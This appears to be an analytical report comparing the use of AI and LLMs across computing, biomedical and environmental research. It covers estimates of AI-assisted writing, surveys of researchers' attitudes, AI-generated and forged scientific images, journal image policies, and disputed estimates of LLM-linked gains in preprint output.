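Some fields had decades of practice with AI methods before ChatGPT. *When AI Meets Science* traces the use of these methods through 227 million works published between 1960 and 2024. An LLM extracted the sentences about methods from each abstract and classified whether any of the methods were AI, which separates papers that used AI from papers that only discussed it. In a check against 911 abstracts labelled by people, about 86% of the papers the LLM marked as using AI did use it, and the LLM found about 98% of the papers that used AI.

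Computer science led a steady rise in the physical sciences and engineering from the late 1980s. By the 1990s, about 1% of papers in that domain that reported any method used AI. The life and health sciences grew more slowly and took off only around 2016. By 2024, the differences were large:

| Field or domain | Share of papers with a reported method that used AI, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 23.5% |
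| Physical sciences and engineering overall | 10.7% |
| Neuroscience | 10% |
| Cardiology | 5.4% |
| Life sciences overall | 4.4% |
| Health sciences overall | 3.8% |
| Ecology | Under 1% |

These shares are too low, because many abstracts leave out the methods. When the researchers also read the full texts of papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*, the share found to use AI rose from 1.6% to 7.1% in the life sciences and from 1.5% to 4.5% in the medical sciences. The table therefore probably understates AI use in ecology more than in medicine.

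Ecology is a poor guide to environmental research as a whole. OpenAlex classes environmental science and earth science as physical sciences. Chemistry and materials science had the lowest shares in that domain, but even those were higher than in most fields in other domains, so the shares for environmental and earth science should be higher still. There is a similar split in AI-assisted writing, with LLM-associated words rising much more in *Remote Sensing* than in journals that publish a lot of ecology.

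An early start in machine learning could lead to more LLM use, since a group that already trains models has programmers, computers and data in a usable format. But the timing doesn't prove this, because the same digital work would encourage both. There are also exceptions. The social sciences and humanities had a lower share of AI papers in 2024 than the health sciences, at 2.8%, yet the economists in Anthropic's survey used coding agents far more often than the public health researchers did.

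The size of that gap is uncertain, but tasks don't easily explain it either, because both groups analyse data on computers. Confidential health records could explain part of it, but many economists also work with confidential tax and employment records. Some of the difference may come from what colleagues, supervisors and journals in each field consider normal.

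## Do language, publishing pressure and attitudes explain the differences?

Language strongly affects who uses LLMs for writing, but it doesn't explain why computer scientists used them more than biologists in 2024. Publishing pressure probably accounts for a few percentage points of computing's lead. Computer scientists are also more relaxed than biomedical researchers about admitting that they use AI, but the surveys that compare attitudes found little or no difference between fields in how much people used it.

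### Writing in a second language

Researchers who write in a second language have more to gain from an LLM. Holzwarth and colleagues sorted their open-access biomedical papers by the country of the first author's institution. They estimate that 37% of the 2025 papers from seven mainly English-speaking countries had LLM help, compared with 72% from the rest of the world. Among the 20 countries with the most papers, the UK had the lowest estimate (28%) and South Korea the highest (85%), followed by China (82%) and Taiwan (80%).

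Differences in LLM use between countries can look like differences between fields. Suppose that, in every field, 37% of authors in English-speaking countries and 72% of authors elsewhere use LLMs. A field with 60% of its papers from English-speaking countries would then show 51% use (0.6 × 37 + 0.4 × 72), while a field with 30% would show 61.5%, a gap of 10.5 points.

No average of the country figures, 37% and 72%, can reach 77%, the estimate for the whole collection, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The country figures are more likely to be wrong, because Holzwarth and colleagues used the same list of marker words for every country. Researchers in English-speaking countries already used these words more often before ChatGPT, which makes their AI use harder to detect. For example, suppose 95% of AI-assisted papers contain a listed word. If 50% of human papers also contain one,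 the estimate is 90% of the true rate (0.45 / 0.50). If 80% do, it is only 75% (0.15 / 0.20). In this example, correcting the figures would raise 37% to 49% and 72% to 80%, so most of the gap would remain.

The gap is much smaller when researchers estimate how much of the text is AI-generated. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) analysed over two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024, concentrating on sections such as the introduction and discussion. The estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 4% to 20% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 6% to 17% in papers from English-speaking countries, increases of 16 and 11 points. The paper describes this as growth of about 400% and 183%, which exaggerates the contrast because the starting figures date from before ChatGPT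 and must be mostly false alarms. With final rates of 17% and 20%, the two invented fields would differ by less than one point.

The two studies cover different years, but their choice of measure probably also matters. Many second-language authors want only light correction from AI, which makes a paper AI-assisted but adds hardly any AI-generated sentences.

English proficiency seems to be a factor. Liu and colleagues found that AI-generated text increased more in countries with lower scores on an index of adults' English skills, with a correlation of −0.65. In the Netherlands, which ranks first on the index, the average share of AI-generated text rose from 5% in 2021–2022 to 8% in 2023–2024. In China, which ranks 91st, it rose from 4% to 14%.

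An institution's address is a crude guide to its researchers' first languages. Liao, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) asked 816 researchers about language directly in their survey for *LLMs as Research Tools*. Non-native speakers used LLMs more often for editing, by about half a step on the frequency scale, but not for any of the other five uses in the survey, which included drafting text and analysing data. Language can therefore distort comparisons of AI-assisted writing, but it is a poor explanation for computing's much larger lead in Claude Code use.

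A 20-country survey from early 2024, *Is generative AI reshaping academic practices worldwide?* (Mohammadi, Thelwall and colleagues, 2026), fits this picture only partly. It found that translation was the most common use of AI in research, narrowly ahead of proofreading. Academics in Taiwan, South Korea, India and Iran used AI most, while those in the US, the UK, China and Russia used it least. China's low ranking is the part that doesn't fit, since Chinese biomedical papers had one of the highest rates of AI use in 2025. The survey's questions named ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in China, and Chinese models improved a lot between the two studies, so both results could be right.

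### Comparing fields within the same country

Liang and colleagues found that bioRxiv papers from China and continental Europe had more LLM-modified text than those from North America and the UK. In computer science papers on arXiv, all four regions had reached similar levels by September 2024. Computing's lead over biology was therefore larger in North America and the UK than in China, whereas it should be smaller in English-speaking countries if language were the reason for it. However, a computer scientist at an American university may have grown up speaking Mandarin, and computing may have more such authors than biology does.

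Dorta-González, López-Puig and colleagues (2024) made a more formal adjustment in *Generative artificial intelligence usage by researchers at work*. They reanalysed answers from 1,649 researchers to a survey that the journal *Nature* ran in September 2023. Respondents rated how often they used generative AI at work, from 1 for "never" to 5 for "every day". Dorta-González and colleagues used regression to compare fields while holding constant region, gender, career stage, type of workplace and several other factors.

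On the five-point scale, researchers in environmental sciences and ecology scored 18% lower than those in computing. Biomedical researchers scored 9% lower, a difference that was only marginally significant. These percentages compare scores, not the shares of researchers who used AI. Region made no significant difference.

The model also adjusts for whether someone studies or develops AI, which was associated with 12% higher scores. Many computer scientists do this work, so the adjustment removes part of computing's lead, and the unadjusted gap was probably larger. Region is a weak substitute for language because the regions are very broad. "Europe" includes both British and Italian authors, and "Asia" includes both India and Japan. The low score for environmental researchers is also hard to reconcile with later word counts, in which some environmental journals rank above most biomedical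 ones. Environmental researchers may have caught up after 2023, or they may use AI more for writing than for other work.

Studying a single country avoids some of these problems. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) in the research process* (Andersen, Degn et al., 2025) reports a survey of researchers at Danish universities, conducted in January and February 2024, that received 2,534 responses. Respondents in technical and quantitative sciences reported slightly higher use. Most respondents presumably write in English as a second language whatever their field, so language is unlikely to explain the difference.

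None of these studies compares fields while holding first language constant. Zhehui Liao and colleagues had the data to do this but tested language and field in separate models. They found no significant association between language and field, so language couldn't have created or hidden much of a difference between fields in their sample.

### Pressure to publish quickly

Computer scientists work to conference deadlines, often on the same problems as many other groups, and a preprint lets them show they were first. An LLM that saves two days of writing matters more to them than to someone waiting for a five-year trial to finish. Liang and colleagues looked for signs of this within computer science. The table gives the estimated share of LLM-modified sentences in abstracts from September 2024.

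| Computer science papers on arXiv | Share | Comparison group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author posted three or more preprints in 2023 | 22.9% | Two or fewer | 20.0% |
| More similar to the nearest other paper | 23.0% | Less similar | 18.7% |
| Up to 5,000 words | 22.0% | Longer | 19.3% |

All three differences are in the direction expected from publishing pressure, but they are small. Even the lowest figure in the table, 18.7%, is above the figure for any other field in the study, so computing would still be ahead if all computer scientists posted preprints as rarely as the less frequent group. Publishing pressure could still have a larger effect than these differences show, because someone who posts one preprint a year may feel as much pressure as a colleague who posts five.

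LLM use could also increase output, because scientists who write faster with an LLM can post more preprints. Liang and colleagues grouped authors by their output in 2023, when ChatGPT was already available, so the grouping doesn't show whether high output or LLM use came first.

Some evidence counts against the idea that pressure in crowded topics leads researchers to use LLMs. Liang and colleagues measured how similar papers with high and low LLM use were to earlier work. The two groups were about equally similar to papers from 2022, which suggests that their topics had been equally crowded. The difference between the groups was larger when the comparison used papers from 2023, so LLMs may be making papers more alike.

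Paper length is also hard to interpret. Conferences limit the number of pages, so a longer paper usually has a longer appendix, and authors with more results to report may depend less on an LLM. In computational linguistics, length made no consistent difference, but the sample was small.

Johnson, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Pressure to publish introduces large‐language model risks*, raise the same concern about publishing pressure in ecology and evolution, where careers depend on publications as they do in computing. In biomedicine, Liu and colleagues found larger increases in AI-generated text at lower-ranked institutions and when the corresponding author, who usually oversees the project, was less established. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that frequent posters use LLMs more, because Liu and colleagues counted publications over a whole career, so their most productive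 authors tend to be senior people with secure jobs. A doctoral student who posts three preprints in a year would count as an unproductive author in their study, despite being a frequent poster in the other.

Career stage may matter as much as field. In the regression by Dorta-González and colleagues, senior researchers scored 19% lower than early-career ones, a gap about as large as that between environmental research and computing. A field with many students and few professors would therefore appear keener on AI even if researchers at each career stage behaved the same way in every field. In the survey by Zhehui Liao and colleagues, computer science had fewer senior researchers than other fields.

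### Comfort with using AI

The same survey asked researchers how comfortable they would be, on a scale from 1 to 5, telling others that they had used an LLM. Computer scientists averaged 4.07 for telling peers and 3.91 for telling reviewers, while researchers in biology and medicine averaged 3.37 and 3.21. The survey had no separate category for environmental researchers.

Computer scientists also had fewer ethical concerns, but the clear differences were with other groups. They found LLM editing more acceptable than social scientists and humanities scholars did, and generating data more acceptable than natural scientists and engineers did. Respondents had to imagine a future LLM that never invents facts and always credits its sources, so their answers reflect how they feel about using AI at all, not whether they trust the models of 2024.

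Despite this, computer scientists didn't report using LLMs more than anyone else. Zhehui Liao and colleagues suggest that LLM use may be more normal in computing because so many researchers there study the models. That could make them more open about using LLMs without making them use LLMs more. Across all respondents, use correlated more strongly with an LLM's perceived benefit (0.62) than with its perceived risk (−0.40) or ethical acceptability (0.39). If this still holds, a biologist who finds an LLM useful will often use it despite some misgivings.

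The survey is now old, and the sample was far from random. Only about 1.6% of the 107,346 published authors who received the email clicked on the link, and 40% of those who gave their field were computer scientists. The biologists who answered may have been unusually interested in LLMs, which would hide a real difference in use between fields.

Andersen and colleagues asked researchers in Denmark about 32 uses of generative AI. The researchers generally approved of language editing and data analysis, objected more to using AI for designing experiments and peer review, and disagreed about synthetic data and altered images. Those in technical and quantitative sciences were more positive overall. The Danish Council for Research and Innovation Policy (2025) describes 41% of the researchers as generally positive. Another 35% accepted AI for text and for finding patterns in data but were sceptical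 about using it for ideas or peer review, and the remaining 24% were the most sceptical.

Familiarity with AI could matter more than ethics, and Liang and colleagues offer it as one reason for computing's lead. Liu and colleagues found that biomedical authors who had already published AI research increased their share of AI-generated sentences by an extra 1.2 percentage points, which is small compared with the overall rise of 11 to 16 points. Technical skill also made little difference in sociology, according to *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (2025), a survey in which computational sociologists and their colleagues had similar habits and views.

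### Small steps or a fairer system?

Some life scientists think the lack of strong resistance is a problem. Ivan Jarić and four colleagues argued in *Frontiers in Ecology and the Environment* in 2026 that LLMs are changing their field through "creeping normality", in which people accept a large change because it arrives in small steps (Biology Centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences, *The “creeping normality” of large language models*, 2026).

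An ecologist who can't get a statistical model to run can get help faster from an LLM than from a colleague. Doing this once harms nobody, but if everyone does it every time, researchers have less reason to contact specialists in other methods, regions or groups of species, and they lose the unexpected advice those conversations bring. A colleague might point out that the ecologist is asking the wrong question, whereas an LLM responds to the question it is given. Jarić and colleagues also expect scientists to lose skills such as identifying species, reading natural history and reasoning about statistics. They suggest that laboratories may create fewer positions for doctoral students and postdocs once an LLM can do some of the work.

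These are mostly predictions. Jarić and colleagues would have a stronger case with evidence that, for example, ecologists who use LLMs heavily now consult fewer outside experts. But the speed of the change supports their point about norms. LLM help spread from a minority of biomedical papers to most of them in two years, and researchers are unlikely to have settled what was acceptable in that time.

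The main counterargument is that LLMs remove an unfair barrier. Non-native speakers spend extra time writing in English, and reviewers criticise their language more often. Professional editing is expensive, while a chatbot costs little or nothing. *Situating AI in Environmental Science* (Makhlouf, Leiker and colleagues) makes a similar case for programming. Many ecologists learned R, but many of the best machine-learning packages are for Python, and an LLM can translate between the two. It can also help someone who has only used Excel join a project that depends on code.

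The two sides disagree less than it seems. Jarić and colleagues want scientists to embrace LLMs for proofreading and language editing, and they accept literature synthesis and data extraction under proper human control. They object to LLMs in peer review, funding decisions, ethical questions and the choice of what to study. The two sides disagree mainly over whether people who start with editing will go on to use LLMs for these other tasks. The language argument justifies using an LLM to correct an ecologist's English, but not to choose research questions.

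Better English doesn't fully remove the disadvantage for non-native speakers either. Liang and colleagues cite research in which peer reviewers treated words like "delve" as a sign that the author wasn't a native speaker. Authors who remove such words to avoid suspicion still have language editing to do, though of a different kind.

### Does AI's energy use put environmental researchers off?

Makhlouf and colleagues, who work in environmental science in universities, government, companies and a non-profit, describe rapid adoption of AI in their field, even though the technology uses a lot of electricity and water. They call this resource use a sizable moral concern for a field that studies environmental damage, and say it is hard to quantify because many AI companies don't publish their total energy and water use.

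*Environmental researchers know the impact of AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a University of Exeter study of this tension. The environmental researchers in the study generally knew about AI's footprint, but this rarely led to lasting changes in their work. A few switched to smaller models on local computers. Most placed responsibility on others, such as the universities that choose computing systems, the technology companies that run data centres, or colleagues with supposedly larger models. Some said that pressure to publish made slower methods hard to justify. The article gives no numbers and covers machine learning as well as LLMs, so it doesn't show how many researchers avoided LLMs because of their footprint.

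Ethical objections stop some scientists from regularly using generative AI. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey of 868 scientists who program, 210 people who didn't regularly use generative AI for coding explained why, and 21.4% of them gave ethical reasons, often environmental ones. That is about 45 people, or 5% of all respondents. The respondents came from many fields, so the share among environmental researchers could be higher.

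A survey of climate campaigners shows that concern about AI can be only weakly linked to its use. Climate Advocacy Lab's *AI Usage and Attitudes in the Climate Movement* (2026) found that 83% of respondents were worried about the environmental impact of climate advocates using AI, as were 64% of those who used it every day. The lower figure could mean that worry keeps some people from using AI daily, or that daily users come to worry less.

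Concern about energy therefore probably lowers use a little among environmental researchers, but their journals still show as much AI-assisted writing as biomedical ones. It might have more effect on the use of coding agents, which can use far more computing power than a request to correct a paragraph. Clemson University has been recruiting ecologists and evolutionary biologists for a survey of how they use and view generative AI, which could provide the first direct figures for those fields.

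## How are image generators used in each field?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of papers in each field contain AI-generated images, so the evidence consists of individual papers, experiments and journal rules. Scientists in all three groups of fields use image generators to illustrate papers. Some also use them to make synthetic data for training or testing other models, and dishonest authors can use them to fabricate evidence. Synthetic pictures of animals are particularly useful to ecologists, forged results are mainly a worry in biomedicine, and computing researchers often study the generators themselves.

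### Diagrams and observations

A diagram shows what its author believes, such as how one protein activates another, while a photograph of cells under a microscope is supposed to show something that happened. Elisabeth Bik, who searches papers for manipulated images, calls such photos "proof that the experiment happened" in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*.

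If an image generator draws an arrow backwards in a diagram, a reader who knows the subject can notice, and the text still explains what the author meant. A generated microscope image may have no visible mistake. Even if it is realistic and biologically plausible, it is worthless as evidence because no tissue was ever under the microscope. Better image generators garble fewer labels, which makes diagrams safer, but they also make fake observations more dangerous.

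The best-known failure of an image generator in research is a diagram of a rat with absurdly large genitals, which appeared in a paper that a journal retracted in 2024. The Star's *Flood of ‘junk’* (2024) also mentions a figure of human legs with too many bones. These pictures were embarrassing but unlikely to mislead anyone. A tidy diagram with one wrong arrow could do more harm because readers might not notice the error.

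Some authors now describe using image generators more carefully. For the review article *Gut Microbiome-Driven Strategies to Overcome Immunotherapy Resistance in Microsatellite-Stable Colorectal Cancer* (2026), the authors planned three figures, had ChatGPT render them and checked the results. In a plant and soil study, *Targeted Recruitment of Cross-Kingdom Phosphate-Solubilizing Microbes Drives Asymmetric Rhizosphere Responses* (2026), Gemini generated the sky, the soil textures and a first rendering of the plants, while the authors drew the roots and microbes themselves. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (2026) similarly recommends that people draw or verify every arrow, label, number and scale.

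Researchers can also have AI write code that draws the figure. *PCSK9 in the Immunometabolism of Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) first used OpenAI's image generator for two illustrations, then rebuilt both with AI-assisted Python code during revision. Anyone can rerun that code or correct a label in it. The original prompts weren't kept, and even with them the generator might have produced a different picture.

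Charts fall between diagrams and observations. *Barriers and facilitators of employment in severe mental illness* (2026) used ChatGPT to turn a table of quality ratings into a heatmap, a grid in which colours stand for values. ChatGPT may have written and run plotting code, in which case the colours follow from the table, but if an image model drew the grid directly, any square could be wrong. The ratings are published, so readers can check the heatmap against them.

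### Synthetic tissue images

Biomedical researchers can use synthetic scans and microscope images to train a model when real examples are scarce, to share data without compromising patients' privacy, or to teach students. How the images should be evaluated depends on their purpose. Extra training images, for example, are useful if the resulting model does better on real images, even if people can tell that the extra ones are synthetic.

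Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, tested whether people could tell synthetic tissue images from real ones. They further trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on either 3 or 15 photographs of stained mouse kidney. They then asked students at German universities to judge eight real and eight artificial images each, and 816 finished. The 526 students with experience of tissue images were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the 290 without it and the 50% expected from guessing.

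Students recognised fakes made from 3 training photographs more often than they recognised real images, but they recognised fakes made from 15 less often than real images. Ten of the experienced students got all 16 images right. If everyone in that group had a 69.3% chance of getting each image right, only one or two would have managed this by luck, so a few people are probably very good at telling fakes from real images.

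An experienced pathologist might also do better than these "experts", who were mostly undergraduates. But the students knew that some images would be fake, which readers of a paper normally have no reason to suspect.

### Forged results

More recent forgeries have fooled experienced researchers too. For *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 52 authentic images from 16 published studies. Some were western blots, in which bands show how much of a protein is present, and others were photographs of tumours grown in laboratory animals. They used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to alter a copy of each image so that it appeared to show a different result.

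Twenty-four PhD-level researchers who knew these kinds of image well and regularly reviewed papers judged the 104 images with an average accuracy of 50.5%. They flagged 38.5% of the forgeries and the same percentage of the genuine images, so on average they were no better than chance at telling the two apart.

Luo and colleagues also tested three commercial AI detectors. Given one forged and one genuine image, the best detector would rate the forgery as more suspicious 79% of the time, and the worst 48.5% of the time, about the same as chance. Even 79% is too low for routine screening. A detector of that quality might, for example, catch 70% of forgeries while flagging 27% of genuine images. If one submitted image in a hundred were forged, about 97% of the images it flagged would be genuine.

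The experiment doesn't show how often an attempted forgery succeeds, because Luo and colleagues discarded the failures. It also covers only two kinds of image, and the detectors were designed mainly for ordinary pictures. Bik says that two tools made for journals, ImageTwin and Proofig, help to find reused images but have trouble with AI-generated ones. The tools compare figures with millions of published ones, and a newly generated image may have no earlier copy to match.

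Faked images are a problem outside biology too. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, an article on materials science, cites a blind survey of 250 scientists in which experts correctly told real microscope images from generated ones only 40% to 51% of the time. Biomedicine is probably more vulnerable to faked images than computing or ecology, because blots and tissue images are often the main evidence for a claim. The main result is more often a score in computing and a set of counts or measurements in ecology, which can be fabricated in other ways.

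Image fraud was a problem before generative AI. Hartung and colleagues cite a 2016 study of 20,621 papers that found inappropriately duplicated images in 3.8% of them. Nobody knows how many forgeries AI has added since. A low number of detected cases would not show that forgeries are rare, because experts and detectors both miss so many.

### Simulated animals and landscapes

In their guidelines for ecologists, Ferrari and colleagues mention programs that simulate images of organisms and landscapes, and "digital twins", which are virtual replicas of ecosystems. A digital twin is meant to model how an ecosystem behaves, so it may not involve image generation.

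Synthetic images of animals are mostly useful for training recognition software. *Lacking Data?* (2025) is about using synthetic images to make up for a shortage of muskox photographs in wildlife surveys. *Generating Synthetic Wildlife Health Data from Camera Trap Imagery* (2026) applies the idea to animals with hair loss or in poor body condition, because a recognition program needs many images of such animals before it can find them reliably.

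Generated images can enlarge a dataset without making it more representative. If an ecologist has 50 summer photographs of muskoxen from one valley and generates 5,000 more, a program trained on them may get better at finding muskoxen in that valley in summer. The generator can also draw muskoxen in snow, but it would base them on pictures from its own training data, which may look nothing like the view from a survey camera. The generated pictures can't be used in a population estimate because they aren't observations of real animals.

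Blair, Khidas and Marshall (2025) note in *Leveraging synthetic data produced from museum specimens* that models trained on synthetic images often do poorly on real photographs. They created their images from 3D scans of museum specimens, so each image is based on a real animal's body. This method uses computer graphics rather than a prompted image generator, and it gives researchers more control over anatomy. With either method, the only convincing test is on real photographs that the model hasn't seen.

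Simulated landscapes are more useful for communication. In *How widespread use of generative AI for images and video can affect the environment*, Rillig, Mansour and colleagues (2024) list this use among the opportunities, along with biodiversity surveys and filling gaps in images. Gap filling needs particular care because the filled area is a prediction, so any trees an ecologist counts there may not exist.

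A generated picture can help residents discuss how a restored valley might look, but it can't show which species would return and may make restoration look prettier than it is. Wartmann and Cary (2026) compared chatbots' images and descriptions of rewilding, which means letting natural processes restore land, with material from British rewilding organisations. Both emphasised dramatic scenery and appealing wildlife, according to the University of Aberdeen's *AI's wild take on rewilding*. The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *Digital natures in the AI era* reports that red squirrels, beavers and butterflies were common, while scrub, carcasses, reptiles, amphibians and people who live and work on the land were largely missing. Since the organisations' pictures had the same bias, the chatbots may have learned it from similar images.

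### Image generators as a research subject

Computer scientists are building tools to draw figures for their own papers. *SciFig* (2026) presents a system that generates editable scientific figures, with a test set taken from AI papers. Many figures in those papers show a neural network as blocks connected by arrows, so the system may work less well for other sciences. The paper also warns reviewers not to mistake a polished figure for a correct method. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) tests whether image models get the text, meaning, structure and conventions of a scientific figure right. Tests designed for natural images leave these out.

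In research on image generators, the generated pictures are themselves observations. If a computer scientist prompts a model for a picture of a hand and gets one with six fingers, the picture is evidence of how the model behaves. A paper can still mislead by showing the best five pictures out of 500, or by attributing pictures to the wrong model. A ban on generated images would make it hard to report the results of this research.

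Computer scientists also study how to detect generated images. For *SciFigDetect* (2026), AI agents read openly licensed papers, wrote prompts based on their text and figures, generated new figures and filtered out poor ones. Detectors trained on figures from one generator did poorly on figures from another, so journals might have to update a detector whenever a new generator becomes popular. *TextFake* (2026) reports that many detectors look for faint traces in the pixels, which dense text hides. That could make labelled scientific figures harder to check than ordinary photographs.

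### What journals allow

The publisher's policy often matters more than the field, because the largest publishers have journals in all three fields. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* permits the use of AI for explanatory images such as flow charts and schematics if the caption discloses it. Authors must produce charts from the underlying data by a reproducible method. They may not use AI to create or alter images that represent primary observations, even to adjust brightness. In *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, Zhang (2026) explains the rules by distinguishing conceptual diagrams from evidence.

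Springer Nature is stricter about diagrams. Its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* says "Generally no" to generative AI images, including scientific diagrams but not flow charts or simple graphs. One reason is copyright, which applies to diagrams as well as photographs. *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* (2026) lists exceptions for images that are legally sourced, directly about AI or based on verifiable scientific data. An AI-drawn picture of a cell pathway could therefore be acceptable in an Elsevier journal but not in a Springer Nature one.

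The table compares these rules with those of several societies and specialist publishers. The rows for JAMA Network, the American Chemical Society (ACS) and IEEE (an engineering and computing society) rely on *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026), a policy tracker from Manusights, a company that checks manuscripts. The other societies' rules come from the Ecological Society of America's (ESA) *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, the American Geophysical Union's (AGU) *Text Graphics Requirements* and the Seismological Society of America's (SSA) *AI guidelines*.

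| Publisher or society | Fields | AI-made illustrations | AI-made images of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | All three | Some types allowed, with disclosure | Not allowed for primary observations |
| Springer Nature | All three | Generally not allowed | Generally not allowed |
| JAMA Network | Biomedical | – | Clinical images only within a disclosed research design |
| ACS | Chemistry, some environmental | Allowed with a caption statement, except in contents-page graphics | Not allowed |
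| ESA | Environmental | Allowed with disclosure | No separate rule |
| AGU | Environmental | Disclosure required | – |
| SSA | Environmental | Discouraged | Discouraged unless part of the research design |
| IEEE | Computing | Disclosure required | – |

Biomedical journals differ on whether they allow AI-generated images. Of the 100 neurology journals in *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, 37 allowed them, 39 did not and 24 had no stated position. Among 84 endocrinology journals with AI rules, 50 allowed them and 5 prohibited them, according to *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals*. These counts combine diagrams with data images, so they don't show how many journals allow AI-generated diagrams but ban AI-generated data images. Some publishers are starting to treat the two differently. Manusights recorded in November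 2026 that *PNAS* now allows limited AI use for illustrations but still bars it for images that represent research data.

IEEE's disclosure rule suits computing fairly well because generated images can be legitimate results there, but it doesn't cover the many computing papers that appear at conferences with their own rules. The environmental societies also rely largely on disclosure. ESA applies the same AI rule to a generated drawing of a food web and a generated photograph of an animal, although ordinary rules against fabricating data would forbid presenting the photograph as a sighting. Elsevier's ban would also cover a fake camera-trap photograph, but all its examples of primary research images are from laboratories and clinics.

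## Do papers written with AI differ in number and quality?

Scientists who use AI publish more than those who don't, although the best-known estimates of the difference are probably too high. There is less evidence on quality. Complex, polished prose is no longer a sign that a paper is good, and this seems to be as true in biology as in computing. The clearest difference between fields is in retractions, which are more common for AI-based papers in nearly all health fields but not in computer science.

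### Output on three preprint servers

In *Science*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They collected 1.2 million from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, a server for the social sciences, law and the humanities. They left out arXiv's core AI categories, such as machine learning and computer vision, so that the boom in AI research wouldn't inflate the results.

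To identify LLM users, they applied the vocabulary method of Liang and colleagues to each abstract posted after ChatGPT's release, using GPT-3.5 rewrites of older abstracts as the AI sample. They counted an abstract as LLM-assisted if the estimated share of LLM text was above 10%. The estimate is much noisier for a single abstract than for a large collection.

Kusumegi and colleagues followed people who had posted at least four preprints from 2018 to 2021. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the month of their first abstract flagged as LLM-assisted onward. They then compared each adopter's monthly output before and after adoption with that of authors who never had a flagged abstract.

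| | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in output after adoption | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| The same, counting only abstracts estimated as over 50% LLM text | 20.1% | 15.8% | 42.5% |
| Extra papers a year, from a separate model | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Average papers per author in 2022 | 2.38 | 1.65 | 1.83 |

Biologists seem to gain more than arXiv authors in the first row but less in the second and third, so the table doesn't show which group gains more. ArXiv is also a poor stand-in for computing, because it includes physics, mathematics and several other fields. Adding the AI papers back raised the arXiv estimate to 47.6%, so computing may have gained more than the arXiv average. Estimates were positive in 138 of 148 arXiv fields and in all 86 fields with at least 200 authors. Environmental researchers don't appear as a group, because ecologists mostly post on bioRxiv and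 climate scientists on arXiv.

Authors' first language seems to matter more than their choice of preprint server. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 40.0% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are only a rough guide to first language, but the gap is consistent with LLMs saving the most time for people writing in a second language.

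### Does the detector just find prolific authors?

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) argues that authors tend to be labelled AI "adopters" in busy months partly because they post more papers then. If a detector flagged 15% of papers at random, an author who posted one paper in a month would have a 15% chance of being labelled an adopter that month, while an author who posted four would have a 48% chance.

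Kusumegi and colleagues left the adoption month out of their main estimates, but this doesn't solve the problem. The month before adoption can't contain a flagged paper, and months without flagged papers tend to be quiet ones. If a share p of papers gets flagged and an author's output varies randomly around a steady average, expected output in the month before adoption is only (1 − p) times the average. Output then returns to normal, which looks like a rise of

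1 / (1 − p) − 1

With p at 15%, this is an 18% rise in output for someone whose habits haven't changed at all.

Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and found an average rise of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale. They then replaced the LLM detector with flags unrelated to AI. The rise was 0.37 when they flagged abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find", and 0.30 when they flagged papers at random. When they applied the LLM detector to papers from before ChatGPT, the rise was still 0.11.

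Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the false rise depends on how many papers are flagged, so a fair comparison needs random flags at the detector's own rate of 14.7%. At that rate, the rise for LLM adopters still exceeded the false rise by 0.119, or about 13%. They conclude that the false rise is small compared with the real association, but their numbers don't support this very well. If the total is 0.36 and only 0.119 is left after the correction, about two-thirds of the original estimate could come from the way they dated adoption. They argue that the correction is too harsh because prolific LLM users also collect more of the random flags. That is a fair point, but the size of the real association remains uncertain.

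They also tried four designs that avoid the problem:

- Authors flagged in 2023 posted 17.3% more in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. There was no comparison group, so this includes anything else that changed between those years.
- Newly flagged authors were compared with authors who had posted equally often that month but hadn't yet been flagged. Their output rose by about 7% more. This is probably too low, since some of the comparison group adopted LLMs later.
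- Authors tended to post more in the quarter after one in which their abstracts contained more LLM text.
- Flagging the most LLM-like 0.2% of papers gave a rise 15.3% larger than flagging the least LLM-like 0.2%.

None of these designs showed a rise in data from before ChatGPT, so the association seems real. However, a realistic figure for arXiv is probably closer to 10% or 20% than to 36%.

Even a correct figure wouldn't show that LLMs caused the increase, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that it does. A doctoral student about to finish a thesis, for example, has good reasons both to try ChatGPT and to post several papers that year. Also, if one co-author uses ChatGPT, the whole team is counted as adopters, which matters most in biology, where teams are large. Kusumegi and colleagues checked this using statements in bioRxiv papers about who had done what, and the results were similar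 when they counted only people who had helped write their first flagged paper.

The dating problem also makes it risky to compare fields. If the detector flags 5% of papers in one field and 25% in another, the false rise is 5% in the first and 33% in the second. A field that uses LLMs heavily, as computing did in 2024, would therefore appear to benefit more from them even if nobody's output had changed. Renault and colleagues tested only arXiv, and the reply has no separate estimates for biology, so there is no reason to treat the 52.9% for bioRxiv as more secure than the arXiv figure.

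One way around this is not to identify users at all. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a literature survey by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a study by Qi and colleagues of over 2.1 million records from four preprint servers. The study found that authors submitted and revised papers faster after ChatGPT came out, particularly in computational fields. This is some evidence of a larger effect in computing, although other things changed at the same time.

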